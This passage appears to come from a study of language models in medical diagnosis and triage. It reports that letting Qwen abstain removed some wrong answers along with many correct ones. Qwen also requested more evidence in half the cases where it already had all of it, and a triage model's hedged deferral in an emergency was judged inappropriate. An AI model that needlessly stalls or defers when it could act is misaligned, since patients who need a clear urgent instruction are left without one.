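The additional options eliminated 14 of the 32 wrong decisions but also 43 of the 105 correct ones, and new errors replaced most of the old ones. Qwen left 46% of the situations undecided, up from about 32%, and the share of its remaining diagnoses that were correct fell from 77% to 72%.

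Choosing its own question did little to improve Qwen's diagnoses. Qwen was correct 43.8% of the time after getting the answer to a question it had chosen and 38.1% of the time after getting a randomly chosen fact, a difference that could easily be chance. Even when it had all the evidence, Qwen requested more in half of the cases. GPT did so in 2%, so another model might give better results. A longer conversation might also help, since Qwen could ask only one question. The cases tested diagnosis rather than urgency.

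Some patients need more time or information before anyone can rank them. In a study of the internal activity of triage models, Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a clinician classify 16 of a model's free-text answers without seeing the correct labels. The clinician marked 6 of the 16 as deferrals, while the model deferred in only 4 of 60 cases. For one patient whose correct level was home care, the clinician thought the model had settled on an answer too early, because the nature of the illness would only become clear with time.

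In another case, an emergency, the clinician judged the model's hedged answer to be an inappropriate deferral because the patient needed a clear instruction to get urgent care. A deferred case therefore still needs a provisional urgency level, since waiting for review can delay an emergency as much as a wrong ranking does. Giving every deferred case a high level until it is reviewed is safer, but with 20% of cases deferred, this could add up to 200 urgent reviews per 1,000 patients.
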